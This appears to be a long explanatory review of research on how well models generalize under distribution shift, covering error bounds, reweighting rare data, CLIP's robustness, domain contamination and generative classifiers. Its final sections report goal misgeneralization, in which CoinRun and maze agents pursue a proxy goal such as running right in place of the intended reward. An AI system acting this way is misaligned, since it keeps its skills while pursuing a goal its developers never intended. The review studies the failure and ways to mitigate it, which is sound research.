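For r = 0.01, −ln r is 4.61. At γ = 1, the first number is 1.69/4.61 = 0.37 and the second is 0.72, so the limit is 37%. At γ = 0.1, the numbers are 0.17 and 0.23, so the limit is 17%. The full theorem gives tighter limits than this simplified formula.

| γ | Share of the domain covered by an even spread with this γ | Simplified limit on error | Full limit on error |
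|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 36% |
| 3 | 5% | 80% | 77% |

A model with a 1% error on evenly spread inputs can have a 36% error on a test with γ = 1, because an uneven test distribution can put 36% of its inputs in the 1% of the domain where the model is wrong and scatter the rest elsewhere. If the test inputs were spread evenly over 37% of the domain, γ would be the same but the error could be at most 2.7%. Improving the model lowers the limit on test error only slowly. With an error of 0.1% on evenly spread inputs, the simplified limit at γ = 1 is still 25%.

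The guarantee therefore covers average performance across varied conditions but does little for any one unusual person. A kind of case that makes up a thousandth of the domain has a γ of 6.9 when tested on its own. A model with a 1% error on evenly spread inputs could get every such case wrong.

Domains with many dimensions are a problem for the same reason. If a test distribution covers 90% of the range in each of 100 independent directions, it covers only 0.003% of the whole domain, which corresponds to a γ of 10.5. Loukas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect a model to withstand every diverse shift unless γ is small.

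They also point out that the theorem doesn't account for the built-in preferences of real models, which come from their design, data representation and training method. A network that tends to learn shapes may do well on rare inputs without evenly spread data, while one that tends to learn backgrounds may do worse than would be expected from its average error. Nor does the theorem account for the limits of finite samples. It assumes that the developer can reach the same error on any distribution, but reaching 1% on evenly spread inputs may take far more examples than reaching 1% on mostly typical ones. And a developer who knows something about the test distribution can often do better by preparing for it.

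Another difficulty is that an even spread depends on how one measures the domain. Cars with evenly spread speeds do not have evenly spread stopping distances, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Photographs and moral dilemmas have no obvious scale, so two developers could both spread their data evenly and end up with different collections.

### Giving rare inputs more weight

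Developers can rarely collect evenly spread data, but they can give rare inputs more weight in training. If p(x) is the density of the training data around an input x, a weight of 1/p(x) makes every region count equally. Loukas and colleagues suggest capping the weight at β, which gives min{1/p(x), β}.

Suppose three kinds of input fill equal parts of the domain but make up 90%, 9% and 1% of a collection. For each kind to count for a third of the total, the weights must be about 0.37, 3.7 and 33. A cap of 10 leaves the first two weights unchanged and lowers the last to 10, so the rarest kind counts for 13% of the total, which is less than a third but still far more than 1%.

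The cap matters because large weights make training depend heavily on a few examples, which may be mislabelled or atypical. The paper's bound on error includes a term that grows in proportion to β and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. At 95% confidence and with 10,000 examples, this term is 163 percentage points without the cap, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the cap, the term is 49 points, but the weighted data is no longer even, which adds 23 points, for a total of 72. With a million examples, the total is 16 points without the cap and 28 with it, so a cap makes most sense when data is scarce.

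Weighting can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, since the common examples count for less. In the example above, the most common kind falls from 90% of the total weight to 43%. A model that cannot fit all the examples will then make more mistakes on common inputs and fewer on rare ones.

The method of Loukas and colleagues produces the same shape as Treviranus's "lawnmower of justice", though they do not mention it. Multiplying the density p by min{1/p, β} gives a curve that is flat wherever p is above 1/β and keeps its original shape elsewhere, just as if the top had been cut off at height 1/β. The theorem therefore gives the lawnmower a mathematical rationale that Treviranus did not supply, provided that the lawnmower cuts according to density across the whole domain. Having equal numbers of people at each distance from the average would not flatten the density. When people differ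 in many ways, there is far more room at the edge than in the middle, so the middle would stay crowded.

In practice, the methods differ because weighting keeps every record and mowing discards many. Sagawa and colleagues found that deleting common examples worked better, even though keeping more data should favour weighting. They also found that large networks could memorise the few heavily weighted examples. The theorem cannot explain these results because it leaves out how networks learn.

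Loukas and colleagues first tested their weights on an artificial problem, in which a small network classified points in a square. When the training points clustered in the middle, spreading them out lowered the worst-case error. Weighting also lowered it at every training size they tried, so more data from the same clustered distribution did not remove the benefit of weighting.

Results on real data were mixed. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the score counted every species equally. On cameras absent from the training data, the basic method raised it from 31.0 to 31.5, which is within the variation between runs, and the best of several refinements raised it to 35.5. Accuracy on familiar cameras did not fall. A cruder method that gave extra weight to rare labels lowered the score on new cameras to 26.2 and accuracy on familiar cameras from 75.7% to 70.8%, so the choice of what to treat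 as rare appears to matter as much as the decision to favour it.

On coloured digits like those Arjovsky describes, weighting alone barely helped on images where colour usually pointed to the wrong answer. An ordinary network scored 10%. The best combination of methods, which also involved choosing the version of the network whose settings had changed least during training, scored 37%, with wide variation between runs. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The theorem gives no guarantee here because it assumes that each input has one fixed right answer, whereas the relation between colour and label reversed.

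Weighting also depends on estimating how rare each input is. Loukas and colleagues estimated rarity from the internal representations of a network already trained on other data, so an input counted as rare if its representation was unusual. On some datasets, the estimate was too poor for weighting to improve the results.

### Rare cases and missing cases

Giving some training examples more weight cannot supply a kind of input that the training data lacks. Yang and colleagues show that if every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, however small, and only finitely many rules are possible, then enough examples will make the error as low as the developer likes. If some inputs have no chance of appearing, this guarantee can fail even when the training data is endlessly varied. For some training distributions of this kind, every method has at least a 50% chance of exceeding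 a certain error rate under one of the possible rules, no matter how many examples it receives.

Varied training data helps a system choose between possible rules only if the data can include inputs on which those rules differ. Footage of wheelchairs rolling forward never includes those inputs, however much the streets and the weather vary.

When the decisive case is rare but not absent, increasing its share of the data reduces the number of examples needed. A developer needs about 3,000 random examples for a 95% chance of including a case that occurs once in a thousand inputs, but only about 300 if it occurs once in a hundred.

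A developer could also wait for failures and correct them, as Hogan expects robotaxi companies to do. Theoretical results are more favorable to this approach. Suppose that exactly one input in an infinite domain is exceptional. A model that treats every input as ordinary until it encounters the exception, and then memorizes it, will make only one mistake. But no number of training examples fixed in advance can ensure that the exception comes up before the model is in use. Yang and colleagues use this example to distinguish a guarantee that there will be few mistakes from a guarantee of when the last one will occur. For some sets of rules, a developer can have the first without the second. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it is much less acceptable for a car.

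### Variety of tasks

The results so far concern variety of inputs. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies variety of tasks, which is closer to the proposal to train language models on new types of decision. In its setting, all tasks share a representation that reduces each input to a few useful numbers, and each task combines those numbers in its own way.

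Suppose a model learns to predict sale prices, rents and the cost of new floors from records about houses, and all of these depend only on a house's size. The model can learn to work out size from the records, but nothing teaches it to work out how well a house is insulated. These tasks will therefore not prepare it to predict heating bills, which depend on insulation. Adding a hundred more tasks that depend only on size would not help.

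Tripuraneni and colleagues measure diversity with a number ν, which says how well the training tasks cover everything in the shared representation that a new task might need. With t training tasks, n examples of each and m examples of the new task, the extra error on the new task is at most roughly proportional to

(1/ν) × √[(C(H) + t × C(F))/(n × t)] + √[C(F)/m]

Here C(H) is the complexity of the shared representation and C(F) is the complexity of the part specific to each task. If no task uses some part of the representation, ν is zero and the bound is infinite.

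In the simplest version, each task is a weighted sum of the shared numbers, and ν measures how well the tasks cover the direction they cover least. Suppose 90 tasks depend only on size and 10 only on insulation, all equally strongly. Then ν is about 0.1. With 50 of each, ν is 0.5, and the first term of the bound is a fifth as large. Adding 900 more size tasks to the original 100 lowers ν to 0.01, which by itself would make the first term ten times as large. The larger number of tasks also shrinks the square root in that term, but by a factor of 3.2 at most, so the term is still at least three times as large as before. The insulation tasks now make up a smaller share of the average that training minimises, much as rare inputs make up a small share in ordinary training.

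When the tasks do cover every direction, the model can learn a new task from far fewer examples. If inputs have 1,000 features but the shared representation needs only ten numbers, the new task may require about a hundredth as many examples as learning it from scratch.

The theorem supports choosing training tasks for what they add to the training set, but it only partly models the proposal for language models. It assumes that the tasks share a representation that the chosen type of model can express. It also assumes that inputs come from the same distribution in every task, including the new one, so it covers unfamiliar tasks on familiar inputs. Finally, it assumes that the model receives m labelled examples of the new task before anyone tests it, but an AI system that faces a serious decision for the first time may have none.

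### Learning a task from the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their settings, which is called in-context learning. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how diverse training tasks affect this ability, using a much simplified version of the network design behind language models. Each task is to predict a number that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the model has to infer the weights from the prompt. One can picture each set of weights as a direction in space.

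The researchers compared training on two families of tasks with training on a single family that covered the same directions. Such training usually begins with a long plateau, during which the model hardly improves. With two families, the plateau's length changes by a factor of roughly

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

where κ measures how much the families overlap, from 0 for no shared directions to 1 for complete overlap. With no shared directions, the factor is 1, so diversity does not speed up training at all. The largest saving is about 17%, when κ is 0.17. In one of the paper's simulations, the families shared four directions and had eight that they did not share, which gives a κ of 0.5 and a saving of about 12%. Sharing helps because the model meets the common directions in both families and learns them first, after which it learns the others quickly. The formula relies on an approximation of how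 the two stages interact, but simulations agreed with it closely.

Diversity had a clearer effect on which new tasks the model could handle. After training on both families, it could handle any blend of their directions, including blends that had no chance of appearing in training. Given a long enough prompt, the only error left was random noise in the answers. For tasks outside these blends, the error rose with the square of the sine of the angle between the task and the training directions. The model missed a quarter of the variation in the answers at 30 degrees and did no better than always guessing zero at 90 degrees.

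Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design, on prompts of numbers. They also trained it on curves. When the training prompts covered three basic wave shapes, one shape per prompt, the model could predict blends of all three. With only one shape in the training data, its error grew as the test curves differed more from that shape.

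In these experiments, variety helped the model handle combinations that were not in its training data. But combinations are easy when the tasks are weighted sums, since a model that can find the weights in two directions can add them together. Other tasks do not combine so simply, as Yang and Park's experiment with cities showed. A language model that has learned to be honest with a customer and to obey a shutdown request may still be unprepared for a case in which the two conflict.

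## Controlled experiments with image classifiers

The theorems do not predict how well a real network will recognise sketches after training on photographs. To find out, researchers train several copies of a network on different data and compare them. Image classifiers suit this method because a small one takes only a few days to train.

Much of this work has tried to explain why CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, stayed so accurate on unfamiliar images. The main experiments, from 2022 to 2024, used models that are now outdated, but research from 2025 builds on their results.

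### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Most of the experiments start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Several test sets use the same categories but differ from the photographs in one respect:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with small differences.
- ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds.
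- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassified.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions.

A high score on one of these tests does not by itself show that a model is robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that accuracy on ordinary test images reliably predicts accuracy under a shift, so a better classifier usually does better on both. They therefore proposed measuring effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under a shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

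effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is a line or curve fitted to the scores of a set of standard models, usually ones trained on ImageNet.

For example, suppose standard models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy on photographs score 20%, 30% and 40% on sketches. The line through these results predicts that accuracy on sketches will be 40 points below accuracy on photographs. A new model that scores 85% on photographs and 46% on sketches has an effective robustness of one point, because the line predicts 45%. A model that scores 65% on photographs and 45% on sketches does slightly worse on sketches, but its effective robustness is 20 points, because the line predicts only 25%.

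Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. The standard model scores 80% on photographs and 40% on sketches. If half its answers are replaced with random guesses, which are almost never right with 1,000 categories, its scores fall to about 40% and 20%. The line predicts 0% on sketches for a model that scores 40% on photographs, so this change adds about 20 points of effective robustness. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the accuracies themselves.

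The choice of ordinary test images matters too. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the website Flickr. Switching the ordinary test from ImageNet's images to YFCC's reversed the conclusion about which models were more robust. ImageNet's test images are already a mild shift for a model trained on Flickr photographs, so they lower its ordinary accuracy. That lowers the accuracy predicted for it under the main shift, which makes it look more robust. The paper proposes predicting accuracy under the shift from both ordinary tests at once.

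### What made CLIP robust

CLIP was trained on 400 million images and their captions, collected from the web. It has one network for images and another for text, trained together to match each image to its own caption rather than to other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the closest match. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy when they are tested on ImageNetV2 instead of ImageNet's own test images, while CLIP models lost about 6.

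In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the training objective of matching pairs.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP-style models on the photographs with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with category labels. When accuracy on unfamiliar images was plotted against accuracy on the standard test, both kinds of model fell roughly on the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP-style models with the text network from OpenAI's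 CLIP raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues also experimented with data on which CLIP training does produce robust models. A CLIP model trained on 15 million YFCC images scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. They trained another network on the same images without captions, then trained it further on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. Its effective robustness was similar, although it had no language model.

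More than a hundred variations of the text prompts changed effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Models trained on ImageNet with similar matching objectives showed little or no effective robustness. For the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies, in which training on a random part of a collection lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

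This left the source of the images, which the paper describes as a more diverse training distribution. The elimination is convincing, but it does not establish that diversity was the reason, because the experiments replaced one whole collection with another, and ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways besides variety. Taori and colleagues had already noticed that the most robust models were mainly ones trained on far more data than ImageNet, but that some models with extra data were no more robust. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on a mixture of collections were less robust than those trained on the best collection alone and more robust than those trained on the worst. If variety alone were responsible, one would expect a mixture to do better than any of its parts.

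### Quantity against variety

A year later, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. It studied models that are first trained on a general collection of images (pre-training) and then on a specific task (fine-tuning), in this case identifying 182 animal species in about 130,000 photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers changed only the pre-training data and tested the models on photographs from other cameras.

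The number of pre-training images mattered most. Models pre-trained on 5,000 ImageNet images were about as robust as models without pre-training, but those pre-trained on 25,000 were noticeably more robust, and adding more images improved robustness further.

With the total fixed at either 300,000 or 60,000 images, using four times as many categories and a quarter as many images of each left effective robustness unchanged. Variety within categories didn't matter either. A "bird" category made up of 12 kinds of bird was no better than one made up of four. Even the subject of the images hardly mattered, since pre-training on ImageNet's objects worked about as well as pre-training on its animals, although the task involved only animals.

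The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Fang and colleagues ruled out quantity in the sense of more images from the same collection, for a model tested without further training. In the wildlife experiments, the extra images came from outside the task's own data. The model would otherwise have learned only from a limited set of fixed cameras, so 25,000 general photographs added many new backgrounds, angles and kinds of lighting. Increasing the quantity of images therefore also increased the variety of contexts.

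Ramanujan and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to the CLIP studies, and its result agrees with Fang's. They trained CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million web images and tested them without fine-tuning. The tenfold increase in data did not significantly change effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on sketches, although all the models were more robust than models trained on ImageNet. They suspect that only much larger differences in dataset size would have an effect.

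Researchers also used "diversity" to mean different things. In the wildlife experiments it meant the variety of categories and of kinds within each category, nearly always in natural photographs. Fang and colleagues compared collections that could differ in style, setting and source. Ramanujan and colleagues got a different result when they also changed the type of image. Pre-training on computer-generated fractal patterns gave much less robustness than pre-training on natural photographs, even with ten times as many patterns. Realistic images from an image generator did as well as photographs at 150,000 images and slightly worse at 1.2 million.

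The wildlife results may not hold for other shifts. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on one style of image and tested them on another. For most pairs of styles, pre-training on ImageNet made no clear difference to effective robustness. It helped models fine-tuned on infographics recognise sketches, but merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 broader ones removed this benefit. In the wildlife task, the same change had reduced the benefit only slightly.

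A developer who wants more robust animal recognition could reasonably collect more photographs without worrying much about which categories they show. But the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of domain variety, the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness.

### Near-duplicates and whole styles

CLIP may have scored well on ImageNet-Sketch only because it had trained on sketches. ImageNet contains very few sketches, so the test is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet. But CLIP's training images came from the web, which has many.

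Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first examined the training images most similar to the test images. OpenAI's training data for CLIP is private, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed repeats to cut it from 400 million images to about 200 million. In the full collection, they found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close match in the training data to 69% on sketches with a near-exact copy.

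They then found the ImageNet image most similar to each test sketch and removed every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. By their measure, this made LAION as dissimilar to the test sketches as ImageNet was. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For a model with that score, the line predicts about 14% on sketches, so the retrained model's effective robustness was still about 31 points.

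The result rules out copying as the main explanation, but the model can still have seen the test's style of image in training. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the method removes the most similar sketches from the training data but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. A model trained on what remains still learns what sketches look like. Researchers call it domain contamination when the training data includes a domain that the test treats as unseen.

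Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole domain. They sorted 19,000 web images by hand into natural photographs, renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, and ambiguous images such as collages. They used most of these to train classifiers to sort the full collection. To avoid letting renditions through, they accepted only images that the classifiers labelled with at least 98% precision. That left 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions. They also found that at least 11 million renditions had survived the removal of near-duplicates in the 2023 experiment.

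The researchers then trained CLIP models on four collections of 57 million images each. They also cleaned the test sets, because some supposed renditions were photographs and vice versa.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
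| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on random web images, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. On the original, uncleaned tests, accuracy on renditions fell a little less, from 40.7% with random web images to 22.0% without renditions in training.

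The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each collection, so the photographs and renditions probably show different objects. This difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the model trained only on photographs still recognised objects in photographs as well as the other models did.

These 57 million photographs varied in almost every way except style, with far more objects, places and camera angles than ImageNet. Yet training on them gave effective robustness on renditions much closer to that of ImageNet models than to that of ordinary CLIP models. Removing renditions from the training data had almost no effect on robustness in tests of unusual photographs, such as ObjectNet. CLIP's advantage on those tests may come from a real ability to generalize, or from the many oddly angled photographs on the web. No one has run the equivalent experiment for these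 tests, because it is hard to define the domain to remove. The 2023 paper raises this problem for ImageNet-A, whose images have little in common except that a network misclassified them.

A small amount of the missing style in the training data greatly improved accuracy on it. The random web images contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, plus many ambiguous images, and gave nearly the same accuracy on renditions as a collection with 28%. Models that had trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so some of what they had learned from photographs applied to drawings. But adding a few renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

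The paper's text recommends one to three photographs per rendition for the best overall accuracy on photographs and renditions together, but the caption to the same result gives the reverse, one to three renditions per photograph. Both ranges include an equal mix. The best ratio was consistent across the sizes tested, but it depends on counting both domains equally, so a developer whose users mostly send photographs would want fewer renditions.

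For most practical purposes it doesn't matter whether a model recognises sketches by generalizing or because it trained on sketches, because a developer who knows which kinds of images users will send can collect some of each. The difference matters for kinds of images that nobody anticipated, and a test doesn't show how a model will handle those if the test's domain is already in the training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that web collections have probably exposed models like CLIP to most existing test domains. It therefore calls for harder tests, and proposes a different fine-tuning method for data that is truly unfamiliar.

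### Training on some domains and testing on another

The 2024 experiment removed every rendition, and with them all variety of style, so it could not show whether training on paintings and clip art helps a model recognise sketches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. The researchers trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 categories in several styles. They tested the models on 15 categories, including lions, pizzas and traffic lights, in one style at a time. They kept the training sets comparable in size, so any large difference in results should come from the mixture of training data.

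| Style tested | Photographs only | Photographs and all other styles | All styles, including the tested categories | Share of the gap closed by other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | none |
| Quick doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |

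The last column compares the gain from training on other styles with the gain from training on everything, including pictures of the tested categories in the tested style. For sketches, training on other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while training on everything raised it by 24.8. Training on varied styles therefore helped the models with a style they had not seen, but for every style, more than half of the gain from training on everything came from including pictures of the tested categories in that style.

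The choice of added styles also mattered. Clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most with clip art. Kempf and colleagues conclude that diverse domains are essential but that overlap between them also matters. A new domain is more useful if it shares features with the one where the model will be used, but a developer preparing for unknown situations cannot check this in advance.

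Adding images in the tested style could even reduce accuracy if they covered only some categories. When the training data included sketches of the other 330 categories, accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested categories was 28.1%, slightly below the 30.1% for models trained on no DomainNet sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that, because every training sketch showed one of the 330 categories, models could learn a shortcut and rule out the tested categories, such as lion and pizza, whenever the image was a sketch.

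To check, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap. The models could evidently combine what they had learned about sketches with what they had learned about lions, as long as they had not also learned from the training data that the two never go together. The same risk applies to any incomplete collection of marginal cases, such as footage in which every wheelchair moves forward.

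The models failed differently on doodles. Those trained on doodles of 330 categories recognised new doodles of those categories about half the time, but doodles of the other 15 categories only 1.7% of the time. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features and units with the other styles than those styles shared with one another. The network seems to have learned to handle doodles separately, so training on photographs of lions, for example, did not help it recognise doodles of lions.

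The experiments used base collections of roughly half a million to 10 million images, much smaller than the ones used to train CLIP. Adding other styles to the largest, a set of captioned web images, still improved accuracy on sketches, but only from 48.3% to 51.2%. That collection already contained many sketches, so the models had less to gain. Ordinary classifiers also benefited from more domains, though CLIP models did consistently better. This differs somewhat from Fang and colleagues' finding that captions add no robustness, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain the difference.

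A network's ability to combine a known object with a known style seems to depend on how many combinations its training data covers. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of images, concepts and combinations separately. They found that greater variety improved this ability, but more images alone did not. Greater coverage also brought the networks closer to representing each image as a sum of parts, one for each concept. Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with this structure can handle every combination after training on only a few, the same advantage that weighted sums gave the models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. They also tested CLIP and another large pre-trained model, which did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, so these models seem to have the structure only in part.

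### Changing the learning method instead of the data

These experiments all changed the training data and kept the method much the same. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed the method instead of the data. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns the probability of the whole image given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label.

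Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cows and camels, 5% of the cows and 95% of the camels stand on sand, and 99% of the cows and 1% of the camels have a cow-like shape. If shape and background vary independently within each species, the probability of a cow-like shape on sand is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for a cow and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for a camel. A classifier using these probabilities would correctly choose "cow" for a photograph of a cow-shaped cow on sand.

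An ordinary network could in principle learn to weigh shape and background in the same way. But once it can label most photographs confidently from the background, it learns little more from them, and it may memorise the rest. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it must learn more than the background.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, they added random noise to it several times. Each time, they had the model remove the noise given each possible label, and they then chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they trained a small language model to predict each comment after a marker for its label, and chose the label that made the comment most probable. They tested both kinds of classifier on five standard benchmarks, training every model from scratch and choosing its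 settings without any information about how the test data differed from the training data.

| Task | Ordinary network, usual test | Ordinary network, under shift | Generative classifier, usual test | Generative classifier, under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair in portraits | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
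| Satellite images from later years | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

For the tissue slides, "under shift" means average accuracy at the new hospital, while for the other tasks it means accuracy on the model's worst group. The generative classifiers did better under every shift, but on portraits an ordinary network with balanced labels nearly matched them, at 68.9%. On online comments, they improved on the worst group but lost nearly 11 points on the usual test.

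Li and colleagues found effective robustness on the portraits and comments, and possibly on the tissue slides. The largest gain was on birds, but it did not count as effective robustness because the generative classifier was also much better on the usual test, and its scores on the two tests were related in the same way as those of ordinary networks. A developer would still prefer the generative classifier for the birds because it did better on both tests.

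The researchers also checked other explanations. Larger ordinary networks did no better on the birds. On the comments, the same network design scored 35.7% on the worst group with the ordinary objective, 35.4% with an added task of predicting the text regardless of its label, and 61.4% with the generative objective, so the benefit came from modelling the input separately for each label.

Results on shifted versions of ImageNet are less consistent. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a classifier built on VAR, another kind of image generator. It was more robust than standard networks on ImageNet-A but had no noticeable advantage on the other shifted tests. A diffusion classifier did better on sketches than all but one of the ordinary models. The gain may therefore depend partly on the type of generator. Generative classifiers also require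 a lot of computation, because they process an image separately for every possible label, and diffusion models need several attempts for each. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation currently required impractically high.

The method also does not help when the real feature is less reliable than the shortcut. If only 93% of cows and 7% of camels had a cow-like shape, the probabilities for the cow on sand would be 0.0465 for "cow" and 0.0665 for "camel", so the classifier would wrongly choose "camel". Li and colleagues found a similar limit in artificial data. When they made the real feature noisier, a simple generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

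A generative classifier still needs some marginal cases. Even with the more reliable shape, the calculation favours "cow" only if more than 1% of the animals in the training data, or more than five of each 500, stand on the unexpected background. If no cows stood on sand, nothing in the training data would show the classifier that a cow could stand there.

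## Controlled experiments in driving, robotics, games and physics

Researchers have run the same kind of comparison on systems that act, such as game-playing programs, robots and cars. They mostly do this in simulation, where they can easily move an object or change the weather.

### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. CoinRun is a simple video game used to train agents this way. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right.

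In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this kind and then put coins at random positions in new levels. The agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers let it pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, so it seems to have learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal, is now called goal misgeneralization.

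The agent's score does not show the problem clearly. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, an agent trained with the coin always at the right still got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Most of the coins it collected were probably already in its path.

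### How many varied levels it takes

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random position in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. As the share rose, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end less often. At 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, they did so about a third as often as at 0%, an estimate from the published graph, which doesn't give exact figures. Agents also died or got stuck more often as the share rose, perhaps because reaching a coin in the middle of a level takes harder jumps than running past it.

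The 2% share in CoinRun is smaller than the 7% of mismatched photographs needed in the cow example, where the shape rule also made mistakes. In CoinRun, going to the coin always earns the reward, so even a few levels with the coin elsewhere favour that rule.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a different variation, in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of every training level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere. The training levels therefore did not have to cover the whole range of coin positions, as long as the coin was not always at the end of the level.

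In other games, agents need a larger share of levels that separate the intended goal from a shortcut. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games and varied this share from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. With ordinary training, agents needed a share of about 10% in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. Training for much longer slightly lowered the required share in the dish game.

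The paper proves that a small share of levels with the cheese elsewhere can fail to correct an agent that always runs to the corner, because rare levels, like rare inputs, barely affect an average. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 2% of levels, the agent loses at most 0.02 on average, so training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible average can leave it uncorrected. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

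### Choosing levels by how badly the agent does

If separating levels are rare, a developer can look for them and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by measuring regret, the difference between the most reward any agent could get on a level and the reward the agent actually gets. An agent has high regret on a level where it runs to an empty corner. A second program collects high-regret levels during training and replays them, and a more advanced version also edits them to make similar ones.

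In theory, this solves the problem, because an agent whose average regret is at most 0.05 on the worst possible selection of levels will also average at most 0.05 on every other selection from the same set. In the experiments, all the regret-based methods worked in the corner game when 1% of the levels were separating levels, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. The best method worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

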